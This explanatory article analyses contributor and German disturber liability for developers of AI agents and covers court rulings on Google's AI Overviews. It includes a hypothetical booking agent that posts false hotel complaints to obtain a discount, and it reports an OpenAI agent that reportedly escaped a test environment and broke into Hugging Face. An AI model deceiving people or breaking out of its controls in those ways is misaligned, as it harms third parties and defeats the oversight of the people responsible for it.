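# Contributor liability without fault for developers of widely deployed AI agents

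## What it means to answer for a wrong someone else commits

Contributor liability is the legal responsibility of a party that helped cause another person's wrong without committing or intending it. Courts and legislatures have placed duties of this kind on auction sites, hosts of unlawful posts and owners of open Wi-Fi networks. Claimants and lawmakers are now asking whether similar duties bind companies that develop artificial intelligence, above all when their models run inside AI agents. These systems pursue a task by taking actions, such as browsing, writing code, sending messages or making payments, with little human supervision. A developer's model may run in agents used by millions of strangers. What the developer owes when one of those agents harms someone depends on legal distinctions that are much older than computers.

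### A note on a supermarket noticeboard

Suppose a supermarket keeps a noticeboard by its entrance, and a stranger pins up a note that falsely accuses a local plumber of stealing from customers. The stranger's note is the *primary wrong*, the unlawful act or result to which someone else has contributed. The supermarket is a *contributor* because it supplied the board and the passing readers, though it did not write the note or want the plumber harmed.

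If the plumber sues the supermarket for lost work, a court will normally ask whether the supermarket caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the supermarket's conduct. That can be hard to answer, because the stranger might have taped the same note to a lamp post outside.

Most claims for damages also require *fault*, meaning intent or negligence. The supermarket acts with intent if its manager knows the accusation is false and leaves the note up to ruin the plumber, which makes it an accomplice rather than a mere contributor. It is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, for instance if the manager receives several complaints and never checks the board. If the staff check the board every hour and the note hung there for ten minutes, nobody at the supermarket is to blame, and a claim that requires fault fails. Only *strict liability*, a duty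 to pay for harm even after taking all reasonable care, would still make the supermarket compensate the plumber.

Legal systems use strict liability, which is liability without fault, sparingly. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) explains how English law treats AI harm that nobody intended. It is a non-binding statement drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It concludes that strict liability is generally unavailable, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products, including AI inside a robot or a machine, but not most pure software.

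American law draws a similar distinction, between products and services. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a person harmed by a product can sue anyone in the supply chain, usually without proving negligence, whereas liability for harm from a service usually depends on negligence. Software has traits of both, and they argue that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous. If they are right, strict liability could be harder to apply to a more capable agent than to a simple one.

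### Orders, damages and fines

The plumber wants the note gone and wants money for the lost jobs, and the law treats these as separate remedies. An injunction orders the supermarket to take the note down and perhaps to keep it from going back up. Damages make the supermarket pay the plumber for the jobs already lost. A fine goes to the state, and a regulator imposes it because the supermarket broke a rule addressed to supermarkets, such as a rule that every public noticeboard must have a complaints procedure. Similarly, banks do not normally answer for their customers' crimes, but a regulator can fine them for sloppy money-laundering checks.

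"Liability without fault" often covers only an order to stop. A court can order a blameless supermarket to remove a note because removal takes little effort and the note should not be there. Making the same supermarket pay for jobs lost because of the note requires a stronger reason, usually fault. Germany's disturber liability follows this pattern, while American secondary liability, which can lead to damages, requires more than a causal contribution.

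The legal scholar Martin Husovec describes a position like the blameless supermarket's as "accountable, but not liable." His 2017 book *Injunctions against intermediaries in the European Union* examines court orders that compel intermediaries, companies whose services other people use, to help enforce intellectual property although nobody alleges that they did wrong. His 2018 lecture slides of the same title put such orders in their own category, alongside primary liability for one's own wrong and secondary liability for a part in someone else's. The company has this duty only because it is in a position to help.

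The slides trace the idea back well before the internet. In the *Norwich Pharmacal* case of 1973, the British judge Lord Reid wrote that someone who innocently gets mixed up in another's wrongdoing "may incur no personal liability but he comes under a duty to assist". That meant providing information, including the names of the wrongdoers. European Union law later widened the duty by requiring member states to let owners of intellectual property seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services third parties use to infringe. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this requirement to apply whether or not the intermediary is itself liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this distinction between liability and duty to an open Wi-Fi network in 2010, ruling that the operator owed no damages for what strangers did over the connection but had to protect it with a password.

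In a dispute between the jeweller Cartier and internet providers, an English judge concluded that a provider that learns of an infringement must take proportionate measures against it, even though the provider is not liable for the infringement. Husovec (2018) questions whether EU law requires this.

Husovec also criticizes the orders themselves, in part because a rights owner can profit from a website block that costs more than it is worth. An owner will ask for a block whenever the expected benefit exceeds the owner's share of the cost. Suppose a block is worth €20,000 to the owner, who pays €8,000 in court costs, while the internet provider spends €30,000 to implement it. The owner gains €12,000, but the total cost exceeds the benefit by €18,000. Husovec proposes making the owner pay the full direct cost, since the owner is best able to judge the benefit.

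Further worries in the slides are that courts end up legislating through their orders and that injunctions redraw boundaries tort law (the law of civil wrongs) had settled. Husovec considers the damage to innovation the hardest problem to solve. The example is the password ruling, after which Germany ended up with very little open Wi-Fi. An order against an AI developer could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because a change to a model affects everyone who uses it.

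### Who stands behind an agent

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model to a copilot and an agent to an autopilot. The model produces text on request, while the agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled through a web browser to order groceries or book flights. In Kolt's hypothetical, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user does not say which methods are acceptable, so the agent has to decide. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes the same point by contrasting a vending machine, which gives the response its programmer specified, with a machine-learning spam filter, which works out its own rules from examples.

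Several companies usually stand between the model and the person it harms. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a model. A start-up adds tools and instructions to it, which engineers call scaffolding, and sells the result as a booking agent. A travel agency uses the agent on its website, where a customer asks for the cheapest possible week in Lisbon. The agent finds that hotels give discounts to unhappy guests, so it posts several false complaints about one hotel, and the hotel loses business.

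The laboratory is the *developer*, the company that trains a model and makes it available, directly or through others. The start-up built the agent. The travel agency is the *deployer*, the customer is the user, and the hotel is the victim. One party can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator and built the agent, and someone who runs an agent for private errands is both deployer and user. The English statement's longer list also includes data providers and hosting suppliers, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group.

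Unlike everyone else in the chain, the hotel never agreed to anything. Herbosch contrasts the driver who chooses an autonomous car with the hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. The driver can weigh the risk or refuse it, but the patient and the hotel cannot.

### Misuse, unrequested harm and false statements

The easiest situation for contributor liability is deliberate misuse. If a fraudster tells an agent to write and send ten thousand scam emails, the fraudster commits the primary wrong and the developer has supplied the means, so the developer is in roughly the same position as the supermarket. English negligence law would seldom make the developer pay. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), another summary of the statement, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous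 or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The second exception could matter a good deal for developers that run their models on their own servers, since they can suspend an account.

Nobody asked for the harm to the smeared hotel. *AI liability enters the real world*, by Penningtons Manches Cooper, recounts a similar episode from July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. In the hotel's case, it is hard to identify another person whose wrong the developer contributed to. The customer wanted a holiday, and the agent cannot commit a tort because it is not a legal person. Vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, fails for the same reason, and Enyo Law reports that nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system. A rule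 about contributing to someone else's wrong therefore cannot apply unless the law treats the unlawful result as enough or treats the agent's act as the company's own.

English negligence law avoids the difficulty because it bases liability on the company's own carelessness. In Enyo Law's view, a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability would depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy and how closely people supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons reports that, as a result, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. English developers may therefore be more exposed to liability for harm nobody requested than for misuse, although contributor liability fits misuse much better.

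When a chatbot tells a user that a plumber is a thief, or an image generator reproduces a protected drawing, it is hard to decide whose statement the output is. If it counts as the company's own, the company is the primary wrongdoer and cannot claim the lighter duties of a contributor. If it counts as the user's, perhaps because the user asked for it and then published it, the company is at most a contributor, like the supermarket. Enyo Law notes that English courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot's words can count as those of the company behind it. A company that presents the chatbot as its spokesman may well have to answer for what it tells people. In defamation, anyone who reviews the output by hand before publication is liable as an editor, which gives a cautious company a reason not to review it. Whittaker notes that the English statement excludes intellectual property, so it gives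 no guidance on infringing output.

### Many hands

The hotel in Lisbon could try to hold any of four parties responsible, and each can say something in its defence. The laboratory did not know that the start-up would let the model post reviews. The start-up tested the agent on bookings and never thought of complaints. The travel agency bought a finished product, and the customer saw only the price. Each may have taken reasonable care given what it could see, but the hotel has still lost business. This is known as the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to a harm that none carries enough blame to answer for it.

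AI supply chains make the problem worse because, according to Enyo Law, no one actor can see the entire chain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents and their safety features, calls this effect "accountability diffusion". It warns that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers, and it finds that developers rarely publish evaluations of the agents themselves.

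Proving causation is another obstacle, because it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards how an instruction led to an agent's action. Law Gazette reports that the English statement's drafters see possible "liability gaps" here. Courts can still ask whether a party materially contributed to the damage even if it was not a "but for" cause, and Whittaker also points to an English exception for parties that materially increased a risk.

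Herbosch is less worried and argues that tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. Courts already decide medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have cured the patient. This comparison helps with causation, but it helps less with identifying who is responsible among many contributors. A patient generally knows which hospital to sue, while the hotel may not even know that an agent wrote the complaints.

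Victims have good reasons to turn to the developer. Customers may be anonymous or unable to pay, and a start-up may have closed by the time a claim reaches court. The developer is usually large and easy to find, because almost all the systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The developer can also affect many agents at once by changing the model.

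Economists of law would add that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian observe that users are often poorly placed to notice a defect in an agent, and may be unable to fix it if they do. They also observe that a provider cannot anticipate how its customers will deploy an agent, so it faces a risk it cannot quantify. On that view, courts and legislators should make clear who is liable for what, and the parties should then divide the risk by contract. Such a contract can settle whether the laboratory or the start-up pays the hotel's claim, but it cannot give the hotel a claim that tort law denies.

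## German disturber liability, from internet auctions to AI models

Under the German rule of disturber liability (*Störerhaftung*), a party that causes or helps cause an unlawful interference must stop it, even if it is not at fault. The rule fits contributors like the supermarket, and German courts have applied it to the internet for more than two decades.

Disturber liability comes from section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects property owners. An owner who has reason to expect further interference can sue for an injunction unless they have a duty to tolerate it, as Hofmann (2026) explains in *Grundlagen des zivilrechtlichen Unterlassungsanspuchs in Deutschland und Europa*. If a neighbour keeps tipping rubble over the fence, the owner can get an injunction without showing that the neighbour was careless.

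Section 1004 mentions only ownership, but courts apply it by analogy to other interests. Bezzenberger's *Durch Beseitigungs- und Unterlassungsansprüche (Abwehransprüche) geschützte Rechte und Güter* lists those covered as the rights in section 823(1), the Code's central tort provision, and every other interest that tort law protects. Reputation is among them, so the plumber could rely on section 1004 in Germany. Copyright and trade marks have their own injunction provisions, and the courts have applied the concept of the disturber to those too.

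### The steps of the claim

The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), restated the test in a ruling on Google's AI summaries. A *direct disturber* causes the interference through its own conduct. An *indirect disturber* willingly contributes to someone else's interference, and the contribution must be "adequately" causal, which rules out freak chains of events. Only the contribution has to be willing, so the supermarket meets that requirement by putting up its noticeboard on purpose, even though it never wanted anyone to defame the plumber.

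Supporting or exploiting another person's act also counts as a contribution if the contributor was legally able to prevent it. The supermarket meets this condition because it can take down any note on its own wall, but the shop that sold the stranger the paper does not.

These conditions alone would still make a great many people liable, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) adds another. In *Dead Island* (2018), a ruling about a pirated computer game, the court explained that disturber liability must not extend too far to people who did not commit the wrong themselves. An indirect disturber is therefore liable only if it has breached a duty of its own, usually a *review duty* (*Prüfpflicht*), the duty to check for wrongs and act on them. How far the duty goes depends on how much checking is reasonable in the circumstances. Courts must also avoid endangering a business model, or making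 it disproportionately difficult to operate, unless the model creates or encourages infringements to a particular degree.

### Whether "without fault" is the right name

LG München I expressly states that an injunction does not require fault. But the review duty is very close to a negligence test, because the court asks whether the contributor did the checking one could reasonably expect. A contributor that did so has breached no duty and wins, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay.

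This requirement predates the case law on AI and applies beyond the internet. Bezzenberger's *§ 1004 BGB* quotes a BGH ruling on neighbouring plots of land in which the court asked whether the disturbance resulted from an omission in breach of duty. The answer depended on whether the way an owner used the land created a duty to protect the neighbours.

Scholars disagree about how to classify disturber liability. Wollin's *Störerhaftung im Immaterialgüter- und Persönlichkeitsrecht* (2018) treats it as liability for a state of affairs, while Zurth's *Der Störer im Privatrecht* stresses how close the injunction is to tort law. Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* reports that several scholars would merge disturber liability into the ordinary duties of care in tort, especially for personality rights such as reputation, but have not agreed on which tort concept should replace it. The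 merger has gone furthest in copyright, where courts now tend to treat platforms as perpetrators.

Disturber liability still differs from negligence in its remedy. The Wi-Fi owner in the 2010 case had neglected a duty but owed no damages. An indirect disturber may still have to reimburse the cost of a warning letter, which was €651.80 in *Dead Island*. Defying an order can cost far more, and the Munich court threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

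Liability is therefore "without fault" for direct disturbers, but the phrase is misleading for indirect ones. An indirect disturber need not have intended anything and owes no damages, but it must have failed to do something it should have done. This requirement gives an AI developer considerable protection, because reasonable safeguards would be a complete defence.

### How much checking the courts expect

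The BGH developed the review duty in a long dispute over counterfeit Rolex watches on an internet auction site. In 2004, according to a later BGH judgment in the same case, it rejected the watchmakers' claims for damages and information but sent their claim for an injunction back to the lower court. That court had to find out whether the sellers had acted commercially, since trade mark law does not cover purely private sales. The site was not itself the infringer because such a platform does not offer the fakes, put them on the market or use the trade mark in advertising (BGH, 2012). Its duty to check began only when it learned of a first infringement.

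In 2007, in a separate case about online auctions, the BGH held that the statutory privilege for hosts does not block injunctions, including preventive ones. When the first case returned to the court in 2008, the court upheld an order, published by MIR, that forbade the site to let third parties offer watches under the Rolex marks unless the watches came from Rolex. According to MARQUES, an association of trade mark owners, the court reasoned that earlier notices and lawsuits should have led the site to install adequate controls. The sellers had labelled their goods as fake Rolexes. A notice about one counterfeit can thus create a "stay-down" duty to prevent the same or an equivalent wrong from recurring.

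The Wi-Fi owner in the BGH's 2010 case, unlike the auction sites, had to take precautions before anyone complained. *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* (Schweda, 2010) reports that someone shared a song over the man's connection while he was on holiday. His router had a 16-digit password, and its encryption was adequate for 2006, when the infringement took place. But he had never replaced the manufacturer's password with his own, and the BGH considered a personal password one of the minimum standards for private computer use. He had to set one as soon as he switched the router on. The BGH later explained that the reasons for sparing auction sites such preventive duties did not apply, since a private household has no business model that the duties could endanger.

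In 2011, the BGH ruled that a blog host did not have to check posts before they went online and could be liable only if it knew of a specific infringement. Feng also cites the ruling for the point that a notice is only an allegation, so a host often has to investigate the facts before it knows whether a post is unlawful.

The BGH took this further in 2016 in a case about jameda, a site on which patients rate doctors. A dentist sought an injunction over an anonymous user's poor rating, as LexBlog's *German Federal Supreme Court specifies monitoring duties of online rating portals* (2016) reported. If a portal's anonymity makes it hard for a dentist to confront a reviewer, the portal must verify a contested review, which can mean asking the reviewer for medical records or prescriptions. Janke (2016), counsel to a regional dental chamber, went further, concluding that the portal must prove the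 treatment took place. The portal had some ability to check the review because, unlike the dentist, it could contact the reviewer.

Search engines have no comparable relationship with the people who wrote the pages they list. In 2018 the BGH therefore limited a search engine's duty to cases in which a specific notice points out a violation that is clear at first glance. According to LG München I, the BGH reasoned that a search engine cannot realistically investigate every page, that people could hardly use the internet without one, and that a general duty to check would threaten a business model that society wants.

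The 2013 search autocomplete ruling is harder to classify, and it matters more for AI. Suppose someone types the plumber's name into a search engine and the engine suggests adding the word "thief". No third party wrote that combination. The BGH held that the operator was responsible in principle for suggestions that its own program assembled from users' queries, and Feng reads the ruling as treating the operator as a direct disturber. But the court also regarded the wrong as a failure to act. It limited responsibility to what the operator was able to prevent and could reasonably be asked to prevent, so the duty began only when the operator learned of the violation. After a complaint, the operator had to prevent such suggestions in future.

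The differences between these cases depend less on who caused the harm than on what the contributor could do about it. A contributor can be required from the start to take an easy precaution that doesn't threaten anyone's business. Where checking is burdensome or the contributor can't get the facts, the duty begins only after the contributor is notified, and perhaps only if the wrong is obvious. An AI developer would presumably face different duties for different safeguards.

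### Open Wi-Fi as a test of incentives

A private household can set a password in a few minutes, but requiring one defeats much of the purpose of a connection meant for strangers. The BGH therefore requires commercial network operators to use a password only after a notice of infringement, because an unconditional duty would make their business disproportionately difficult.

That protection was weaker than it looked. In *Dead Island*, the defendant operated five public Wi-Fi hotspots and two exit points for Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In January 2013, somebody used the connection to share a computer game. The owner of the game's rights had sent the defendant two warnings about other works in 2011, and the BGH considered these sufficient. A password deters all kinds of misuse, not just the sharing of one work, so a single notice of illegal file sharing was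 enough to require one. Telling users that illegal use was unwelcome did not satisfy the duty.

In *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016), a case about a business's open network, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts could still order an internet access provider to secure its connection with a password and to reimburse the costs of the warning and the lawsuit. Operators had hoped for relief under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which shielded companies that merely provide internet access. The Court of Justice required courts to balance the rights owner's property against the provider's freedom to do business and the users' freedom of information, and found that requiring a password was compatible with that balance.

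The German parliament then changed the law so that, from October 2017, rights owners could no longer demand damages or an injunction from access providers for their users' infringements, or recover the costs of pursuing such claims. Instead, they received a narrower right to require a Wi-Fi operator to block particular information if they had no other remedy and the block was reasonable and proportionate. The government described this as a procedure "away from the much-criticised disturber liability".

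The reform could not abolish court orders altogether, because the EU rule on injunctions against intermediaries still applied. When the BGH applied the new law in *Dead Island*, it lifted the injunction but extended the right to demand a block to cover wired connections, such as the Tor exit points. It also held that a court may still order the operator to set a password or, in an extreme case, close the connection. The German Tourism Association's guidance for people who let holiday homes still mentions both possibilities (DTV 2024). But the reform did shift some of the burden to rights owners, who now have to name the measures they want and cannot charge the operator for costs incurred before or outside court.

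Germany had very little open Wi-Fi after the password ruling, as Husovec noted, and the ruling gave people a reason to lock their networks. But that scarcity alone doesn't show how many owners acted because of the law and how many were worried about security or slow connections. Separating these causes would require counts of open networks before 2010, before the reform and after it.

Wagner (2022) argues in *Digitale Ordnungspolitik* that liability makes people take account of the harm they do to others, and that if an activity then no longer pays, society is better off without it. Wagner therefore rejects the common complaint that liability hinders innovation, but adds that the argument holds only if the activity has no other effects on third parties. Open Wi-Fi does not meet that condition because most of its benefits go to strangers.

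Suppose a café's open network is worth €500 a year to passers-by and brings the café €50 in extra custom. Users' infringements do €100 of harm, and the café bears all of it through warning letters. The café saves €50 by closing the network, but society as a whole loses €450. A developer that sells access to its model is in a better position, since its customers pay for much of the benefit. Developers of open-weight models, who let anyone download the trained model and run it, are more like the café. They may stop releasing models even if their liability is modest.

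### Feng's proposal for generative AI

Feng, a doctoral candidate at LMU Munich, argues that German law should apply what German courts have learned from cases about hosts to generative AI outputs that infringe copyright or personality rights. Feng sees a gap in the existing rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software but compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. The EU has withdrawn a separate draft directive on AI liability. The EU's hosting exemption does not apply directly either, because a model's outputs are not material that users supplied for storage.

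Feng's term "provider" covers both the developer of a model and the company that builds a service on it. In Feng's view, the system rather than the provider actively creates the infringing output, and the model's opacity makes a particular output hard to foresee. The provider should therefore be liable for an omission, namely neglecting a duty to prevent the infringement. This duty exists because the provider benefits from the system and can control its dangers. Feng would limit liability to negligence, so an infringing output alone would not make the provider liable. Compliance with the EU's AI Act would be evidence of proper care but not proof of it.

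As with hosts, a provider's duty to act would depend on knowing of a specific infringement, not just knowing that people use its model to infringe copyright. Feng also insists that a human must know of the infringement, since a model may be unable to judge whether an output is unlawful. Providers would have to find out about infringements that are plain from the circumstances, but would have no general duty to monitor outputs. A company that voluntarily searches for infringements should not count as knowing about them merely because it searched. Otherwise it would be worse off than a company that looked away, a problem lawyers call the Good Samaritan paradox.

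Services open to the public, such as chatbots and image generators, would have to respond to notices from victims and from "trusted flaggers", outside organisations that report infringements. Once a provider knew that an output was unlawful, it would have to keep that output and substantially similar ones from appearing again. Services designed for especially risky uses might have to look for infringements without waiting for a notice.

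Developers would be largely exempt when they supply models to businesses or release them as open source. They would not have to act on notices about specific infringements, even from the victims, or install output filters. The exemption applies to each service separately, so a developer would owe these duties for its own public chatbot but not for a travel agency's booking agent that runs on the same model.

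Feng gives several reasons for this line. Business customers decide what a model is for, so they can better foresee infringements, and they are often already regulated in their own sector. Open-source developers lose control of a model once they release it. Businesses can distribute the remaining risk among themselves by contract. Microsoft and Google, for instance, promise to cover some of their business customers' liability if the customers use technical filters and follow codes of conduct.

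Feng most wants to avoid a repeat of a ruling by the regional court in Kiel. An internet portal had automatically compiled information about companies from mandatory public notices and produced false statements. The court held the operator liable as a direct disturber because it had deliberately used software to answer search queries and because it had adopted the resulting content as its own. The court did not consider whether the operator knew about the error. Feng, writing while the ruling was still open to appeal, objects that this standard would force providers to monitor every output. Under the autocomplete ruling, even a direct disturber had no duty to act until notified.

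Feng's standard is hard to meet for false statements. A filter can catch copies by comparing outputs with the training data, but it cannot check whether a claim about a plumber is true, and a user may get around it with a single instruction. Further training can make a model less likely to repeat an infringement, but machine unlearning, which removes what a model has learned, is still immature. Feng would therefore let courts decide case by case whether a provider must add human review.

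### The developer as an indirect disturber

A basic objection to the comparison with hosts is that a blog post has an author whom the victim can sue, at least in theory, while an accusation invented by a chatbot may not. LG München I treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements, partly because the people they defame might otherwise have nobody to sue. If other courts agree, the review duty will matter much less for companies that publish their model's output under their own name.

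The exemption for suppliers to businesses is also hard to reconcile with the usual reason for holding contributors responsible, which is their control. Wagner argues that liability should follow control, and that manufacturers, including the software's programmers, have most of the control over autonomous systems. The user of an autonomous car no longer steers it. Wagner is discussing liability in general rather than interpreting section 1004, but the argument has some force for agents. If a model tends to post false complaints whenever that gets a discount, a travel agency can stop using it or forbid this one tactic, but only the developer can correct the tendency for everyone.

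Feng could reply that a developer cannot judge thousands of complaints about services whose purpose and customers it does not know. This is a good argument for sending the first notice to the deployer, but a less convincing one for letting the developer ignore notices altogether, particularly when several deployers report the same problem. Under the autocomplete ruling, it can be enough that a party has influence over someone who can end the interference. A developer that runs its model on its own servers usually has this influence, since it can suspend a customer's access.

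German scholarship has therefore examined the developer as an indirect disturber separately from the operator of the system. It distinguishes between content that another person publishes and content that the system spreads by itself. The existing test fits the first case well, for example when a fraudster posts defamation written with the model. The developer would have to stop the fraudster only if it were legally able to do so and had breached a review duty.

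An agent that spreads false complaints on its own fits disturber liability less well, because the usual formula refers to a third party who acts on their own responsibility, and an agent is not a legal person. A court could treat the deployer as the party that caused the interference and the developer as a contributor. It could also follow the Munich ruling and attribute the agent's act to the company that offers it. The choice would determine whether the smeared hotel first had to show that the company had neglected a duty to check.

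If the developer is an indirect disturber, a notice could give it either a narrow or a broad duty. The auction site had to look out for infringements of one company's trade marks, whereas the Wi-Fi operator had to take a precaution against illegal file sharing of every kind. A notice that an agent defamed one hotel might require a filter for that hotel's name, which would not protect other hotels. But if the developer could easily make its agents ask for approval before posting any review, the reasoning in *Dead Island* would support a duty to do so after a single notice.

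The timing of disturber liability is a bigger problem with agents than with hosts. A host can remove a defamatory post that is still online, but an agent may have sent the payment or deleted the files before anyone can complain. An order can then prevent only the next incident. To get a preventive injunction, the victim must show that a wrong is coming, and the hotel in Lisbon did not know that an agent was about to review it.

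The developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that others have already downloaded, and a licence that forbids misuse is of little help against people the developer cannot identify. An order to stop misuse of those copies would therefore demand something impossible. But the developer decides whether to release the next version and which safeguards to build into it, so the case for an exemption is weaker for future versions.

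## Google's AI Overviews before the courts of Munich and Berlin

An AI Overview is a short text, written by a language model, that appears above Google's ordinary search results and links to the web pages it draws on. In 2026, courts in Munich and Berlin ruled within four days of each other and disagreed about whether such a text is Google's own. If it is, Google is a direct disturber and can't insist on the lighter duties of a contributor.

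### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, and a subsidiary that mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to LG München I, a Google search on 20 January 2026 combined the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and accused them of luring customers into subscription traps and changing names to avoid being identified. Six days later, another overview accused the parent company of billing people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.

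The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February by letter and e-mail. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firm.

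Google argued that it was only a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. It said it was therefore at most an indirect disturber and had to act only on violations that were clear at first glance, and it denied that the complaints had shown one. It also pointed to bad customer reviews of the publishers. Finally, it argued that there was no danger of repetition because the offending text had disappeared.

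The court disagreed and prohibited eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It found that the new text did not remove the risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. This reasoning would apply to almost any generative system, because a model writes a new answer each time, whereas a host can delete a post for good.

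Google also had to prove that the factual claims about unreachable phones and repeated payment demands were true, because they could seriously damage a business. Reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The court classed other claims as opinions, which German law protects more strongly. But it gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, because an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction and offering such a service is mainly a commercial activity.

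The publishers lost on two points. The allegation that they had a partnership with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and they had not shown that it was false. The accusation that they sold subscriptions by dubious means did not appear in either overview. At most, readers might have inferred it.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

A search engine operator is a direct disturber if it adopts content as its own, and an indirect disturber if it merely helps people find that content. An operator adopts content if a reasonable average user would think the operator has taken responsibility for it. Courts are supposed to be cautious about drawing that conclusion.

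LG München I began by noting that the overview answered the question in its own words. The answer had an introduction, a list of the features of the alleged scam and advice on what to do about it, a structure that none of the linked pages had.

The court gave more weight to the fact that parts of the answer appeared in no source. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious firm, so it is hard to argue that Google was passing on someone else's accusation.

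A broader reason was Google's control over the AI. Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and Google alone could influence the service and its algorithms, so Google had to accept responsibility for the results. This argument would cover everything a model produces, including an accurate summary of a defamatory web page. The other two reasons depend on what a particular overview contains.

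Google relied on the BGH's rulings on search results and autocomplete, which require an operator to act only after a notice. The Munich judges considered neither comparable to AI Overviews. They reasoned that Google can check an overview against the few pages it is based on, and that people could manage without overviews because they would still have the links. They distinguished autocomplete because it suggests questions rather than answering them. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

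Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They also noted that it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might therefore weaken this part of the reasoning, but it would not help with accusations that appear in no source.

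### A duty to check, with or without a notice

Careful checking is normally no defence for a direct disturber. Yet in paragraph 45 of the judgment, LG München I suggested that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after someone had reported it as possibly unlawful. The court did not have to decide this, because the publishers had reported the overview by e-mail and through the form.

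But the court rejected the other half of the search-engine rule, which limits the duty to obvious violations. Suppose an overview states that the plumber was convicted of theft in 2019, although none of the linked pages mentions a conviction. The statement isn't obviously false, so under the search-engine rule Google could leave it up. The plumber couldn't sue the linked websites either, since they never made the claim. The court wanted to avoid this gap in protection, so Google would have to compare the statement with its sources, which it could do without contacting anybody.

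The ruling therefore supports two readings. Under the strict reading, Google is liable for the first false statement, even if no one has complained. Under the lenient reading, liability begins with a notice but covers every violation, however well hidden.

The choice between the strict and lenient readings affects who pays for the first complaint. Under German law, the sender of a warning letter can usually recover its cost only if the recipient was already breaking the law. Suppose a company's agents complete ten million tasks a day and defame someone in one of every million. If all ten victims each day send a warning letter at the €651.80 charged in *Dead Island*, the company would pay about €2.4 million a year under the strict reading and, if it corrects each error when told, nothing under the lenient one. A large developer could afford the €2.4 million, but a start-up might not be able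 to.

Even under the strict reading, fault matters once a court has issued an injunction, because German courts fine a company for violating one only if it was to blame. A company that did everything it reasonably could to prevent a repetition should escape the fine, so the quality of its safeguards becomes relevant again at this stage.

In September 2026 the regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to Google's AI Mode, which answers users' questions and follow-ups. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that AI Mode linked a doctor's name to a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. According to the law firm Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the criminal case was about sexual coercion. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he discovered the statements,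 and Google replied that it would take no action. After a lawyer's letter also failed, the court prohibited the statements without hearing Google first, less than four weeks after the doctor discovered them.

The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements. Pfitzer quotes them as writing that Google would have found the statements to be false if it had presented the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is probably too optimistic as a general method, because a model that retracts a statement whenever someone objects would also retract true statements that people want removed. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is a better test.

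The Aachen order does not settle whether Google would have been liable before the first complaint. The court relied partly on Google's knowledge, since the doctor had alerted the company twice.

### Perfume imitations in Berlin

LG Berlin II (2026), one of Berlin's regional courts, examined AI Overviews and AI Mode under trade mark law. A company in a perfume group complained because both features answered requests for "scent twins" of its brands with lists of imitations and links to the sellers. Above some of the overviews, Google also displayed advertisements for the original perfumes and for imitations.

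The owner of an EU trade mark can take action only against someone who *uses* the mark. The EU's Court of Justice has held that use requires active conduct and direct or indirect control over that conduct, because only someone with such control can comply with an order to stop. The mark must also form part of that person's or company's own commercial communication. An online marketplace does not use a mark merely because its sellers do, but it may if shoppers could believe that the marketplace itself is selling the goods. In 2010 the Court decided that Google does not use a mark when it lets advertisers book it as a keyword, even though they pay Google to do so.

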